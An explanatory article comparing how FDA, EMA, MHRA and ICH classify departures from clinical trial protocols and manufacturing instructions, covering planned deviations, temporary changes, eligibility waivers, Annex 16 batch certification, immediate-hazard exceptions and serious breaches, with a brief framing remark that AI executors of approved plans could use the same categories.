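# How pharmaceutical regulators classify departures from approved protocols and manufacturing instructions, and whether the categories suit AI executors

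## Approved protocols, batch instructions and the people bound by them

In pharmaceutical regulation, a deviation is a departure from a document approved before the work began. The document may be a clinical trial protocol, which sets out who may enter the trial, what treatment they get, and what tests they have and when. Or it may be a manufacturing instruction, which sets out how a factory makes a batch of medicine. Staff repeat the work many times, often at several sites, and eventually a nurse misses a blood test or a dryer runs too hot. Regulators classify such departures by whether anyone planned them and how much harm they could do. The class determines who must be told, who must investigate and what has to change afterwards. AI systems that carry out plans people have approved can also depart from those plans, so the pharmaceutical categories are a possible model for them.

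The quality rules for clinical trials are called Good Clinical Practice (GCP), and those for making medicines are called Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP). Much of the text that regions share comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on guidelines that each region then adopts.

### Who does what in a trial

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes Europe's current GCP text, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its principles and first annex took effect in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the American edition, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025).

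The sponsor, usually a drug company, takes responsibility for the trial and in most commercial trials writes the protocol. An ethics board, called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States and an independent ethics committee in Europe, then reviews the protocol, the consent forms and evidence of the investigator's qualifications. ICH recommends that the board have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one who is independent of the hospital or clinic. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. No participant should enter the trial before the board has documented its approval, and the board keeps reviewing the trial at intervals that depend on the risk. The drug regulator also reviews the trial before a new medicine is given to people.

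The investigator is a clinician who runs the trial at one site and signs the protocol or an equivalent contract, agreeing to follow it. Investigators delegate much of the daily work to nurses, pharmacists and outside firms, but they remain ultimately responsible for it and should keep a record of who does each task.

Monitors, who work for the sponsor, do most of the checking. They compare the reported data with the patient records and look for missing results, odd patterns and departures from the protocol. Some visit the site and others analyse data centrally. Under the EMA text, nobody should monitor a site where they take part in the clinical conduct of the trial. The sponsor also appoints auditors from outside the trial to examine whether the whole arrangement works, and government inspectors can check all of it.

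### Who does what in a factory

A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine. A regulator grants this licence after reading a description of the product and how the company makes it. The licence fixes the registered process and the specification, which is a list of tests with limits for each. For example, a tablet might have to contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the dose on the label and dissolve within a set time.

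The licence is too general to work from on the factory floor, so the company writes a master batch record, which gives the quantities, equipment, steps, times and temperatures for a batch of a given size. (The term in American regulations is "master production and control record"; the European terms are "manufacturing formula" and "processing instructions".) Operators work from a copy for each batch and record what they did, with the actual weights and times beside the prescribed ones.

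The quality unit, which is independent of production, decides whether a batch is fit to sell. It reviews the completed record and the test results, and can reject the batch. European law also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify before release that each batch meets GMP and the marketing authorisation.

A departure from the batch instructions needs an explanation even when every test passes. Laboratories test only a small sample, often destroying it in the process, so a few sterile vials are weak evidence about the thousands left over. The quality unit's confidence comes mostly from knowing that the operators followed a process already shown to work.

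Manufacturing also differs from clinical trials in who approves the instructions. An outside board approves a trial protocol, and the investigator may not rewrite it. A master batch record is largely the company's own document, and the regulator has approved only the parts that appear in the marketing authorisation. An operator can therefore break the company's instruction without breaching the authorisation.

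### What counts as a deviation

For a long time trial staff had no agreed definition of a protocol deviation. ICH's 1996 guideline on trial reports, known as E3, called for an account of important "protocol deviations" and a count of patients withdrawn for "protocol violations", but defined neither term. The US FDA's *E3 Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (2013), which publishes ICH's later questions and answers on the guideline, defines a protocol deviation as any "change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" set out in the protocol. ICH had meant "violation" only for a departure that led to a participant's withdrawal, and it encouraged sponsors to replace the word with "deviation".

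The definition covers departures of any size, regardless of fault or intention. A participant who forgets an appointment causes a deviation, as does a doctor who gives the wrong drug. A deviation need not concern a particular participant. A site deviates if it stores the trial drug at the wrong temperature, and a sponsor deviates if its staff learn too early who is getting which treatment. ICH used the term "important protocol deviations" for a narrower group that might significantly affect the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

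American regulations still don't define a protocol deviation. The FDA set out to fill this gap with a 2024 draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices*, which adopts both ICH definitions. Until then, organisations had used their own labels, including "major", "minor", "critical" and "noncritical". Kaushal Shah of Arizona State University reports in *Protocol Deviations*, a piece for the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, that these varying labels made it hard for sponsors to compare sites.

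The guidance is still a draft. FDA announced it on 30 December 2024 and invited comments. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity, use of international standards in FDA protocol deviations guidance*, reported that industry groups wanted clearer terms and more use of the international standards they already follow. In August 2026, FDA's page for the document still carried the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation". FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers January to 20 October 2026, lists no final version, and none had come out by early December. The draft is also slightly out of date because it refers to the previous edition of the GCP guideline. Even a final version would contain only recommendations. The binding duties come from the regulations that FDA cites, such as the rule that an investigator needs IRB approval before changing the research.

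Manufacturers have less guidance on what counts as a deviation. ICH's Q7 guideline defines one as a departure from an approved instruction or established standard, but it covers only active ingredients. *What is a deviation?*, from the compliance-manual publisher GMP-Verlag, states that no universal definition exists, so each company must settle its own. Most companies include at least any breach of a manufacturing or testing limit. Two factories that run equally well can therefore log quite different numbers of deviations.

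### Where the concept stops

If a protocol sets a visit for day 28, give or take three days, a visit on day 30 complies and one on day 33 is a deviation, though the FDA draft lists small departures from visit windows among its examples of deviations that are not important. Whoever writes the protocol chooses the window, and allowing seven days instead of three would have made the day 33 visit compliant. The agency urges sponsors to set flexible time frames where they can, drop entry criteria they do not need, and cut activities that serve no purpose. Fewer deviations may therefore reflect either better conduct or a more permissive protocol.

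A delegation log lists a site's staff and the trial tasks the investigator has given them. If a monitor finds that a staff member never signed it, someone has to correct the gap, but FDA does not count it as a protocol deviation, since the protocol probably never went into such detail. FDA considers it a GCP compliance issue and wants sites to handle it separately, because counting every such lapse would inflate the number of events that reach sponsors, IRBs and the agency itself.

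The line is not entirely firm, because a missing signature or initial can fall on either side of it depending on which document required it. In the same draft, the agency defines "protocol" to include related plans and procedures, such as the monitoring plan and the statistical analysis plan. If a sponsor wrote the signing of delegation logs into one of those plans, the missing signature could arguably become a deviation. The agency also counts a signed consent form that lacks the participant's initial on one page as a deviation, though a lesser one.

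In manufacturing, ICH Q8, the guideline on pharmaceutical development, lets a company propose a more elaborate permitted range called a design space. This is a set of combinations of materials and process settings that the company has shown to give a product of the right quality. Once the regulator approves the design space, the company can work anywhere within it without asking again. Moving outside it counts as a change and normally requires the regulator's approval.

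A design space is defined by combinations of settings. Suppose a company shows that its granules dry properly in four hours at 50 °C or in two hours at 60 °C, but begin to degrade after four hours at 60 °C. The design space then includes both temperatures and both times, but not four hours at 60 °C. A proven acceptable range is a simpler permission that covers one setting while the others stay fixed. ICH cautions that several such ranges do not by themselves make a design space, because settings that are acceptable separately may fail together.

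Operators must follow the master batch record even when the process has an approved design space. If the record calls for 55 °C and the dryer runs at 58 °C, the batch may still be within the design space, in which case the company has no new process to register. But the operator has departed from the instruction, and American manufacturing rules require the company to record and justify any deviation from its written production procedures. A run avoids any departure only if it stays within both the design space and the batch instruction.

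### Deviations, amendments and changes

A deviation leaves the protocol unchanged. If one participant misses the blood test at week four, the protocol still requires it. An amendment changes the protocol for everyone from then on, and it normally needs the IRB's approval, and sometimes the regulator's, before anyone acts on it. If a site starts using a new procedure on Monday and the IRB approves the amendment on Friday, the site's use of the procedure before the approval was a deviation under the FDA draft.

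A departure from the protocol can count as a deviation even when the site had no choice. Investigators may lawfully depart from the protocol without waiting for the IRB if they need to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. The agency still wants the departure reported as a deviation if it came before the IRB's approval. The term therefore means only that the act departed from the protocol, whether or not the person acted well.

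Repeated requests for exceptions can suggest that the document needs rewriting. When an investigator asks to enrol someone slightly over the age limit, FDA wants the sponsor to consider whether to amend the protocol, so that all investigators follow the same rule.

Manufacturers use the word "change" for what trial staff call an "amendment". Under change control, a company describes a proposed change to a process, instruction or piece of equipment, assesses its effects and approves it before putting it into use. If the change affects something in the marketing authorisation, the regulator may also have to agree. Many manufacturing regulators want planned deviations, which staff decide on beforehand, to go through change control as temporary changes.

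### Causes and remedies

Responding to a departure means correcting it and preventing it from happening again. Suppose a trial site's refrigerator fails overnight and the drugs inside go above their permitted temperature. Staff deal with the immediate problem by setting the affected drugs aside and moving the rest of the stock to another refrigerator. Root-cause analysis then works back from the event to the condition that allowed it. In this case, nobody heard the alarm because it rang in an office that is empty after six. Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) means the steps that remove such a cause and stop the departure recurring. Retraining the staff would not help, because they did nothing wrong, so the site would instead send the alarm to a telephone that someone answers at night. The sponsor might also check whether other sites have the same arrangement.

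Not every deviation calls for this much effort, and the two regulators set different thresholds. Under the FDA draft, when similar deviations recur, the sponsor or investigator should find the root cause, and the sponsor should document the response, which may be a CAPA plan, a revised risk assessment or an amendment. Under the EMA text, if noncompliance significantly affects participants or the reliability of the results, or could do so, the sponsor should analyse the cause, take corrective and preventive action and confirm that it is adequate, unless there is a good reason not to. One serious dosing error would therefore meet the EMA threshold on its first occurrence, while a run of late visits would meet the FDA threshold even if no single visit mattered much.

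### Why one rule will not do for all of them

If one trial participant comes for a routine visit two days after the window closes and another gets the wrong dose, both events fit the ICH definition, and the investigator should document both. The late visit can wait, but the wrong dose may call for treatment that day, and the FDA draft would have the investigator report it to the IRB once someone identifies it, where possible. The agency gives an example of a workable arrangement, in which the sponsor learns of important deviations within a fixed number of days and of the others when the monitor next visits the site. Using the slower timetable for everything could leave a dosing error unreported for weeks, while using the faster one would mean the IRB had to find that error among many late visits.

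The same goes for a factory. An operator who initials a step ten minutes late has departed from the instruction, and so has one who ends a sterilisation cycle, say, ten minutes early. The quality unit can probably close the late entry with a note, because a supervisor who watched the step can confirm that it happened. After the shortened cycle, nobody can be sure that the vials are sterile, so the unit has to hold them back while it investigates and may have to destroy them.

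## Planned, unplanned and emergency departures

Late initials and a shortened sterilisation cycle are usually mistakes, but some departures are deliberate. A doctor may want to enrol a patient who is a year over the trial's age limit. A factory may plan to run next week's batches on a borrowed mixer while its own is under repair. People in both fields often call such a departure a planned deviation, though others object that no such thing can exist. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the term also determines which procedure applies. Staff investigate a deviation after it happens, but they must justify a change before they make it.

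### Can a deviation be planned?

The objection is that "planned deviation" is a contradiction. On this view, a deviation is a departure from what the responsible people have approved. If those people agree to a departure in advance, they alter what they have approved, so acting on their agreement is a change rather than a deviation.

In March 2012, SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research with human participants, applied this reasoning to trials. Its *Recommendation on Protocol Deviations* classifies an intentional departure as a change in the research if the IRB and, where applicable, the sponsor have approved it, and as an intentional deviation if they have not. *GMP: Are there "planned" Deviations?*, an undated article on the GMP Compliance website, goes further for factories, classifying everything planned as a change and only unplanned departures as deviations.

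The stronger version doesn't follow from the argument, which at most rules out deviations that someone with authority approved first. A doctor who enrols an over-age patient without asking anyone has planned the departure, but the approved protocol hasn't changed, so this is a deliberate deviation.

Under the FDA draft, a departure can be a protocol deviation even when the IRB has approved it. The draft adopts the ICH definition, which compares a departure with the design and procedures in the protocol and doesn't mention approval. Usually this makes no difference, because the protocol is what the IRB approved. But if the IRB lets one site enrol one person aged 61 in a trial with an upper age limit of 60, it has permitted the enrolment without changing the protocol. The limit still applies to everyone else, and the new participant still exceeds it. FDA gives a nearly identical case, an over-age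 enrolment with sponsor and IRB approval, as an example of a protocol deviation. It doesn't explain why, but the reason can easily be inferred from the definition.

Approval therefore turns a departure into a change only if it revises the document used to identify departures. An amendment raising the age limit to 65 would do that, but an exception for one person is still a departure because the written limit stays the same.

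SACHRP and FDA both expect the investigator to get approval first, so they differ mainly over how exceptions are recorded. Suppose a trial enrols 400 people and its IRBs approve 30 over-age exceptions. If those exceptions count as changes, a list of the trial's deviations could leave out all 30. FDA counts them as deviations, so the list includes them and a statistician can check whether the result holds up without them. FDA staff consider both the number and the types of deviations when they judge whether a trial's results can be interpreted, so they have good reason to want the 30 on the list, even if it sounds odd to call an approved exception a deviation.

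FDA has long used "deviation" for both unplanned and agreed departures. Its 2008 manual for inspectors, which SACHRP quoted, described a deviation as generally "an unplanned excursion from the protocol", but said it could also be an agreed exception for a single participant. The IRB at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) uses "one-time amendment" for such exceptions, with "prospective deviation" in brackets after it.

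The term "planned" also fails to distinguish departures that someone chooses from those that someone only foresees. In one of SACHRP's examples, a participant on a business trip phones to say that a snowstorm will keep her from the next day's visit. The investigator knows that a deviation is coming but can't prevent it. SACHRP put such cases in a separate class and thought that asking the IRB's permission would usually make no sense. The board might not meet in time, or it might refuse permission for something nobody could stop.

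SACHRP counted it as an intentional deviation if an investigator enrols a patient who has already booked a holiday and will therefore miss one of twelve fortnightly visits. The missed visit is as foreseeable here as in the snow case, but the investigator had no choice about the snow and could have declined to enrol this patient.

### Who has to agree first

In American drug trials, section 312.66 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires investigators to get the IRB's approval before they change anything in the research, unless the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. The rule has no exemption for small changes or for changes that affect only one person. FDA recommends that investigators also get the sponsor's approval, but this cannot replace the IRB's.

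SACHRP wanted prior IRB review even for small planned departures, though it expected most one-time departures to qualify for the IRB's faster expedited procedure. In one of its examples, an investigator wants to ignore a bilirubin level above the trial's limit because the patient has Gilbert syndrome, a harmless inherited condition. In another, an investigator wants to shorten a patient's washout period, the time off earlier medication, from 14 days to 12 to fit around a holiday. In a third, a researcher running a questionnaire decides that two questions would work better in reverse order.

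Device trials follow a different rule, which sorts departures by their possible effect. Under section 812.150(a)(4) (eCFR, *§ 812.150 Reports*), the investigator needs the sponsor's approval for any departure from the plan except in an emergency. If the departure could weaken the plan scientifically or affect participants' rights, safety or welfare, FDA and the IRB must also approve it.

Suppose a participant asks to come in two days before a visit window opens, and the change would affect neither the science nor the patient. The sponsor alone could agree to this in a device trial, but in a drug trial the investigator would have to seek IRB approval. If a departure would affect either, the device rule is stricter, because FDA itself must approve an exception for a single patient. WCG, a company that runs IRBs, says in its handbook that it has separate requirements for planned deviations because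 FDA's drug and device divisions differ on this point.

The device rules grade changes to the whole plan in a similar way. eCFR's *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* allows a sponsor to change a protocol without FDA's prior approval if the change does not affect the validity of the data, the soundness of the plan, or the participants' rights, safety or welfare. The sponsor must have credible information to support this, such as published research or data from the trial, and must notify FDA within five working days of making the change. The sponsor can report minor changes, such as those to monitoring procedures, in the annual report instead.

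FDA wants intentional departures from drug protocols to be "extremely rare", because sponsors should have written enough flexibility into the protocol to make them unnecessary. This is hard to dispute for the age limit. If a 61-year-old can take part safely without distorting the results, then other 61-year-olds probably can too, and the sponsor should raise the limit for all of them. If not, the exception is a bad idea. CHOP similarly advises its investigators to amend the protocol if the same circumstance is likely to arise again. The remaining cases are the rare ones that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria. The patient with Gilbert syndrome may be one, although a sponsor could also add that condition to the criteria once someone has pointed it out.

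### Eligibility waivers

An eligibility waiver is permission to enrol someone who does not meet a trial's entry criteria. American rules allow a waiver if the right bodies approve it beforehand. European practice is much stricter.

The wording of the international GCP guideline is part of the reason. Under the edition that SACHRP quoted in 2012, investigators should not deviate without the sponsor's agreement and the ethics board's documented approval "of an amendment", except for immediate hazards and purely logistical matters, such as a new telephone number. Read literally, this allowed a board to approve an amendment but not an exception that left the protocol unchanged. The current edition, E6(R3), is even plainer in advising investigators to follow the protocol and deviate only where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard to participants. FDA's draft, written with the previous edition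 in mind, is hard to reconcile with that advice.

British law has much the same effect without relying on the word "waiver". Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, the sponsor must classify each modification to what the authorities approved. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* define a "Route A substantial modification" as one likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability or robustness of the data. Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) explains that the regulator and the ethics committee must both approve a substantial modification before it is implemented, except for urgent safety measures. Relaxing an entry criterion that excludes people with weak kidneys from a drug that could harm them would seem to qualify as substantial, and a sponsor could hardly avoid the requirement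 by relaxing the criterion for one patient at a time.

According to MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, European rules are stricter still for devices, because both the EU's medical device regulation and ISO 14155:2026 prohibit protocol waivers and unauthorised eligibility exceptions. ISO 14155:2026, published in March 2026, is the fourth edition of the international standard for device trials. A company running one device trial in the United States and the EU could therefore get an exception approved for an American patient that would be forbidden for a German one. The simplest option for such a company is to refuse waivers everywhere.

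### From "planned deviation" to "temporary change"

Factories used the phrase "planned deviation" for years before any regulator did. The GMP Compliance article traces its official use to a paper that EMA first published in March 2006 and revised in January 2009. The paper addressed small departures from the marketing authorisation that pose no risk to anyone. European countries had no common position on whether the Qualified Person could still release a batch affected by one.

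EMA's *Reflection paper on a proposed solution for dealing with minor deviations* (2009) proposed that a batch affected by a deviation could still count as compliant if the deviation was "minor, one-off and unplanned" and did not influence test results. The active substance and the finished product also had to meet their specifications, and the manufacturer had to carry out a risk assessment. The proposal excluded planned deviations. The company was to handle those through its own quality system and work out beforehand whether it needed a variation, a change to the marketing authorisation that goes through the regulator.

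EMA also thought that companies had caused some of the trouble by putting too much detail into their applications. It did not count a machine's make and model as defining the authorisation's requirements. It advised companies to leave out unnecessary detail, which would leave them with fewer departures to explain. FDA gives trial sponsors much the same advice about visit windows.

The status of EMA's reflection paper was never quite clear. According to *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), a post by inspectors at the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, the industry did not apply the paper consistently. The European Commission then rewrote Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guide, which covers batch release, with effect from 15 April 2016. The annex refers to "unexpected deviations" but does not mention planned ones. EMA later withdrew the paper. Its answers to questions about the annex still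 mention planned deviations, but again only as something the annex does not cover.

Many companies now use "temporary change" or "short-term change" instead of "planned deviation". Staff approve such a change in advance for a set period or number of batches, after which the ordinary process resumes. *FDA Compliance Experts Advise Against Treating Minor Changes As 'Planned Deviations'* (Cox, 2018), a trade press article, reports American advice consistent with this practice. William Mead, however, writes in a chapter on deviations and corrective actions that a deviation can be accidental or deliberate. He gives the example of a necessary, temporary and planned departure from procedure to make emergency repairs.

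The new name matters because a deviation report looks for the cause of something that has already happened, while a change procedure assesses an action before anyone takes it. If a production manager has decided to mix a batch for longer, that decision is the cause, so there is no cause left to investigate. Someone needs to assess, before mixing starts, whether the extra time will damage the product, and a company that files the decision as a deviation may never do this. The GMP Compliance article therefore treats the procedure as more important than the label. A temporary change still needs to be assessed, ideally with a risk analysis, and approved. A company that needs many temporary changes probably has an unstable process.

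The argument that approved departures are changes is stronger in manufacturing than in trials. When the quality unit approves the borrowed mixer for three batches, it can issue a revised batch record for them, and operators who follow that record are not departing from their instructions. The quality unit can only revise the company's own documents, though, not its marketing authorisation. Using a mixer of a different make probably leaves the authorisation untouched. But if the company has registered a mixing time of ten minutes and wants to run for twenty, it would need to get a variation from the regulator first, even if it calls the change temporary.

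### Certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation

Even a well-run factory will sometimes find that a finished batch departed from its licence. Section 3 of the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets the conditions on which a Qualified Person "may consider" certifying such a batch. Because this wording doesn't require certification, the Qualified Person can still refuse.

The batch must meet all the registered specifications for the active substance, the other ingredients, the packaging and the medicine itself. The deviation must be unexpected and concern the manufacturing process or the test methods. The company must investigate it thoroughly and correct the root cause. It must then assess the risk and find that the possible impact on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. As part of that assessment, it considers whether to add the batch to its stability programme, in which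 it tests stored samples over months or years. For biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, it must also consider that any departure from the process can have unpredicted effects.

Unlike the 2009 proposal, these conditions don't require the deviation to be "one-off", so several batches can qualify. But the ingredients and packaging must now meet their specifications too, and the company must find out what went wrong as well as show that the batch is safe. The MHRA Inspectorate said that if the company can't identify the root cause, the Qualified Person can't certify the batch under section 3. An unexplained fault may have affected the batch in ways the tests didn't cover, and it may still be present when the next batch starts.

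Regulators have read the condition on registered specifications differently. These specifications include in-process limits, which operators check partway through production, such as the moisture in granules before a machine presses them into tablets. In 2016, when the UK was still in the EU, the MHRA Inspectorate held that missing any registered specification, including an in-process limit, put a batch outside section 3. Under EMA's more lenient *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a Qualified Person may be able to accept a missed in-process limit if a risk assessment confirms that it did not affect the process or product quality. How much the limit matters depends partly on whether the laboratory can test the same property in the finished product. If the granules were slightly damp but the finished tablets contain a normal amount of water, the batch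 might be certified under EMA's reading but could not have been under the Inspectorate's.

The MHRA Inspectorate wants companies to keep a record of every batch certified in reliance on section 3, partly because a Qualified Person at one site often relies on confirmations from colleagues at another.

### Three days at 29°C

The MHRA Inspectorate gives the example of a company that imports a medicine labelled "store below 25°C". During transport to the EU the temperature reaches 29°C and stays high for three days. The company already has stability data showing no problems after three months at 30°C.

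The risk assessment is fairly easy because the data show that the medicine survived a slightly higher temperature for about thirty times as long. The company can reasonably conclude that three days at 29°C had a negligible effect. It also needs to show that it designed the shipment to stay below 25°C. If it had booked a refrigerated container with a temperature recorder and the cooling unit broke down, the excursion was unexpected. If the product also meets its specifications, and the company has traced the breakdown and fixed its cause, the Qualified Person may consider certifying the batch.

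The company could instead have shipped the medicine without temperature controls because, based on the stability data, it expected the medicine to be unharmed. Even if the temperature, the duration and the condition of the medicine were the same as before, the MHRA Inspectorate would not accept the excursion, because the company would be using its stability data as a "routine" justification for ignoring the registered conditions.

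This distinction matters even though patients would get equally good medicine either way. If good data alone were enough, the company could treat 30°C as its real limit while its licence and label still gave 25°C, and no regulator would have reviewed the higher figure. A company that believes its product can travel at 30°C can apply for a variation and submit the data.

The same three days could fail the test in other ways. The recorder might show the spike, but nobody can find out why the container warmed up. The stability study might have stopped at 27°C, so the company would have no stability data for 29°C. Or the company might discover the broken cooling unit in May and send another shipment in the same container in June.

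### When a deviation stops being unexpected

The June shipment does not come within section 3 because the company already knew about the departure. Under EMA's guidance, a deviation counts as unexpected only "until the time of discovery". Suppose a factory's mixer has been running faster than the registered speed since a repair in March, and a reviewer notices in April, after five batches. All five come within section 3 because the factory made them before it found the fault. A sixth batch started the next day at the same speed would not, because EMA treats the faster speed as a change once it has been discovered. The company must then either return to the registered speed or apply for a variation.

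The mixer did not change overnight, but the company learned about the fault and could have stopped the line. If the company carries on, the sixth batch departs from the licence because someone decided that it should. The investigator in the snowstorm, by contrast, learned of a deviation in advance but could not prevent it.

EMA allows one exception. If the authorities confirm that supply to patients would otherwise be interrupted, a Qualified Person may continue to consider affected batches while the company corrects the cause, provided each batch passes the risk assessment. EMA concedes that these repeated departures are "no longer 'unexpected'", so in substance they are planned departures from the licence.

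A departure also doesn't count as "unexpected" merely because nobody noticed it. The MHRA Inspectorate gives the example of a company that has registered an older method for measuring impurities in a tablet, taken from the British Pharmacopoeia, the official book of medicine standards. The Pharmacopoeia then adopts a newer method, and the company forgets to update its licence. Even if nobody at the factory foresaw the mismatch, the Inspectorate puts it outside section 3, as a failure of the quality system, because the law requires the company to keep its licence up to date. EMA likewise excludes a deviation that arises because the licence holder changed the authorisation without telling the factory. Section 3 covers processes that went wrong despite a sound arrangement, and in both these cases the arrangement itself was unsound.

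### Immediate hazards

A manufacturer can usually quarantine a doubtful batch until someone decides what to do, but an investigator with a patient in danger can't wait. Suppose a participant has a severe allergic reaction during an infusion, and the best treatment is a steroid that the protocol prohibits. The investigator should give the steroid, and American drug rules allow it under the exception for "apparent immediate hazards".

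The exception applies only to immediate hazards, so it would not cover a risk that could safely wait for the IRB's next meeting. The change must also be necessary to eliminate the hazard, which rules out adjustments that are merely convenient. The word "apparent" seems to allow for a danger that looked real at the time but later proved not to be. The device rule covers departures "to protect the life or physical well-being of a subject in an emergency". In Britain, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* allow the sponsor and investigator to take "appropriate urgent safety measures" against any immediate hazard to participants' health or safety.

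The exception can also apply to a whole trial. If several participants develop heart rhythm problems at the highest dose, the sponsor can stop that dose at every site immediately and amend the protocol afterwards. US drug rules then require the sponsor to notify the IRB, and to notify FDA by submitting a protocol amendment.

Everyone who acts without approval has to report it soon afterwards, but the deadlines vary:

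| Trial | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug | Investigator | IRB | Promptly |
| US device | Investigator | Sponsor and IRB | As soon as possible, and within 5 working days of the emergency |
| US device | Sponsor | FDA | 5 working days after learning of the deviation |
| EU medicine | Sponsor | The member states concerned | Without undue delay, and within 7 days of the measures |
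| UK medicine | Sponsor | Regulator and ethics committee | 7 days after taking the measures |

The two American device deadlines start at different moments. The investigator has five working days to tell the sponsor, and the sponsor then has another five to tell FDA, so FDA might not hear of the emergency for two weeks. For drug trials, institutions tend to set their own deadlines for reporting "promptly". The UW–Madison IRB's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* gives investigators five business days in device studies and fourteen in all others.

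The European deadline comes from Article 54 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which applies when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. Britain used to allow only three days. The Health Research Authority (HRA) announced that sponsors would have seven calendar days to give written notice from 28 April 2026. The change covers trials that began before that date, although their sponsors can ask to stay under the old rules for a time. DIA Global Forum, the magazine of a professional association for drug developers, reported that the extension brought the UK into line with international practice. It added that sponsors have already protected participants by the time they write the notice, so they can use the extra days to gather data that will help the regulator assess what they did. The regulator still wants a telephone call, within 24 hours according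 to DIA Global Forum and by the third day at the latest.

If the measure requires a change to the trial's documents, the HRA wants a British sponsor to submit a modification as soon as possible, with a copy of the original notice attached. Where the regulator agrees that the measures were urgent, the modification should cover only those measures, not other changes the sponsor had hoped to make.

SACHRP kept hazard departures apart from the other intentional deviations it discussed, because the regulations expressly allow them. FDA still records them as deviations, and the record is useful even though it can seem unfair to an investigator who did the right thing. A prohibited steroid given in an emergency may still affect the results. It could suppress side effects of the trial drug or improve the symptom the trial is measuring, so whoever analyses the data needs to know which participants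 received it. The sponsor also needs to know, because if investigators at three sites have all had to give the same prohibited steroid, the prohibition may be dangerous.

Because hazard departures are recorded as deviations, a site that handled two emergencies well will show more deviations than a site that had none, and anyone who ranks sites by their totals will draw the wrong conclusion. The UW–Madison IRB has investigators report each hazard departure twice, once as an unanticipated problem and once as a change of protocol. In the problem report, the investigator describes the change and why it could not wait for approval, so the reason stays on file with the deviation.

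## Important deviations and serious breaches in clinical trials

The reason for a departure has little to do with how much harm it could cause. An investigator may reverse two questions on a form deliberately, or give someone the wrong drug by accident. Regulators therefore also grade trial deviations by their possible effects, and they formally define two grades. Sponsors describe important protocol deviations in the trial's final report, but they must notify the authorities of a serious breach within seven days. EU and British rules use both grades, while American rules have no category of serious breach.

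### How the definitions compare

FDA's 2013 edition of the ICH E3 guidance defines an important protocol deviation as one that "might significantly affect" the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. EMA's edition, *ICH guideline E3* (2012), uses "may" instead of "might", with no obvious difference in meaning.

The threshold for a serious breach is higher. Article 52 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Reporting of serious breaches*, covers breaches "likely to affect to a significant degree" the safety and rights of a participant, or the reliability and robustness of the data. British law also requires a significant effect to be likely, but the effect must be on participants' safety, their "physical or mental integrity", or the trial's "scientific value". MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol*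 (2026) sets out this test, which did not change when the British rules were revised in April 2026.

| | Important protocol deviation (ICH) | Serious breach (EU) | Serious breach (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from | The protocol | The protocol or the Clinical Trials Regulation | The protocol or the principles of GCP |
| Probability of an effect | "Might" or "may" | "Likely" | "Likely" |
| Size of the effect | Significant | Significant | Significant |
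| Effect on people | Rights, safety or well-being | Safety and rights | Safety, or physical or mental integrity |
| Effect on the science | Completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data | Reliability and robustness of the data | Scientific value of the trial |

"Significantly" and "to a significant degree" mean much the same, so the main difference in strictness is between "might" and "likely". Suppose a nurse forgets to check a participant's kidney function before a dose, and about one patient in fifty has kidneys too weak for the drug. The omission might significantly affect this participant's safety, but it isn't "likely" to in the ordinary sense of the word. None of the texts gives a percentage for either term.

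EMA seems to apply "likely" more loosely than that. In one example from the appendix to its *Guideline for the notification of serious breaches of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2023), a participant takes the trial drug while pregnant because nobody did the pregnancy test that the protocol required. EMA says only that this "may" harm the foetus, yet it counts the case as a serious breach. One explanation is that EMA considers a person's safety affected once they have been exposed to a serious risk without the check meant to protect them. On that reading, the forgotten kidney test could be a serious breach too, and the two regulatory tests differ less than their wording suggests.

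### "Safety and rights"

Read literally, the part of Article 52 about participants requires a breach to affect both their safety and their rights. That would leave out most privacy breaches, which rarely endanger anyone. EMA avoids this by joining participant safety, participant rights and data reliability with "and/or", so a significant effect on any one of them is enough.

Reading "safety and rights" as "safety or rights" changes the outcome in some of EMA's examples. In one, a coordinating hospital sent follow-up questionnaires to other sites' participants to save those sites some work. It held the participants' names and addresses for this purpose, although they had neither been told nor agreed. EMA accepts that nobody's safety was affected but still considers this a serious breach, because it significantly affected the participants' right to privacy. A guideline can't amend the Regulation,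 so a sponsor could in theory insist on the literal "and". It would then have to argue, implausibly, that the EU legislature didn't mind serious violations of participants' rights as long as nobody was in danger.

The British legal test for a serious breach doesn't mention rights, but MHRA has still treated some privacy lapses as serious. One site emailed an updated information sheet to its 11 participants with all of them copied in, so each could see who else was in the trial. MHRA classed this as a serious breach without giving a reason, though "mental integrity" may be the closest criterion in the test. Another site sent a contractor a laboratory report that still showed one participant's name and hospital number. MHRA judged this an isolated incident and not a serious breach.

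### Why neither class contains the other

EMA states that an important deviation need not be a serious breach "and vice versa", so serious breaches are not simply the worst of the important deviations.

A deviation can easily be important without being a serious breach. Suppose a heart drug trial has 2,000 participants, and its main outcome is how far they can walk in six minutes after half a year of treatment. Staff at one site forget to run the test for one participant. FDA lists missing data on a trial's main outcome as an important deviation, so the sponsor should report it as one. But one missing result out of 2,000 is very unlikely to change the trial's conclusion, and skipping a walking test doesn't hurt anyone.

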